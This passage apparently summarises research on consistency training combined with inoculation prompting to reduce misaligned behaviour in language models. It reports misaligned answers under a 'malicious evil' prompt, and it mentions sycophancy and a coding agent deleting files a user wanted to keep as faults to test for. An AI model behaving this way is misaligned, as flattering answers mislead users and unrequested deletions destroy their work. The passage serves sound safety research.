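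Later work from the same research programme used consistency training to reduce bad behaviour. Gautam and Shah, supervised by Africa, combined it with *inoculation prompting*, which tells a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better without that instruction. The bad behaviour can still return under some prompts. With a prompt labelled "malicious evil", three ordinary models gave misaligned answers 60.1% of the time on average. After inoculation prompting and consistency training, the rates were around 11% to 17%. This fits the idea that consistency training reinforces sound answers, provided that the training targets came from prompts under which the models behaved well.

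Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and to check for misbehaviour again afterwards. For a coding agent, that would include testing how often an ordinary request to tidy up leads it to delete files the user wanted to keep.
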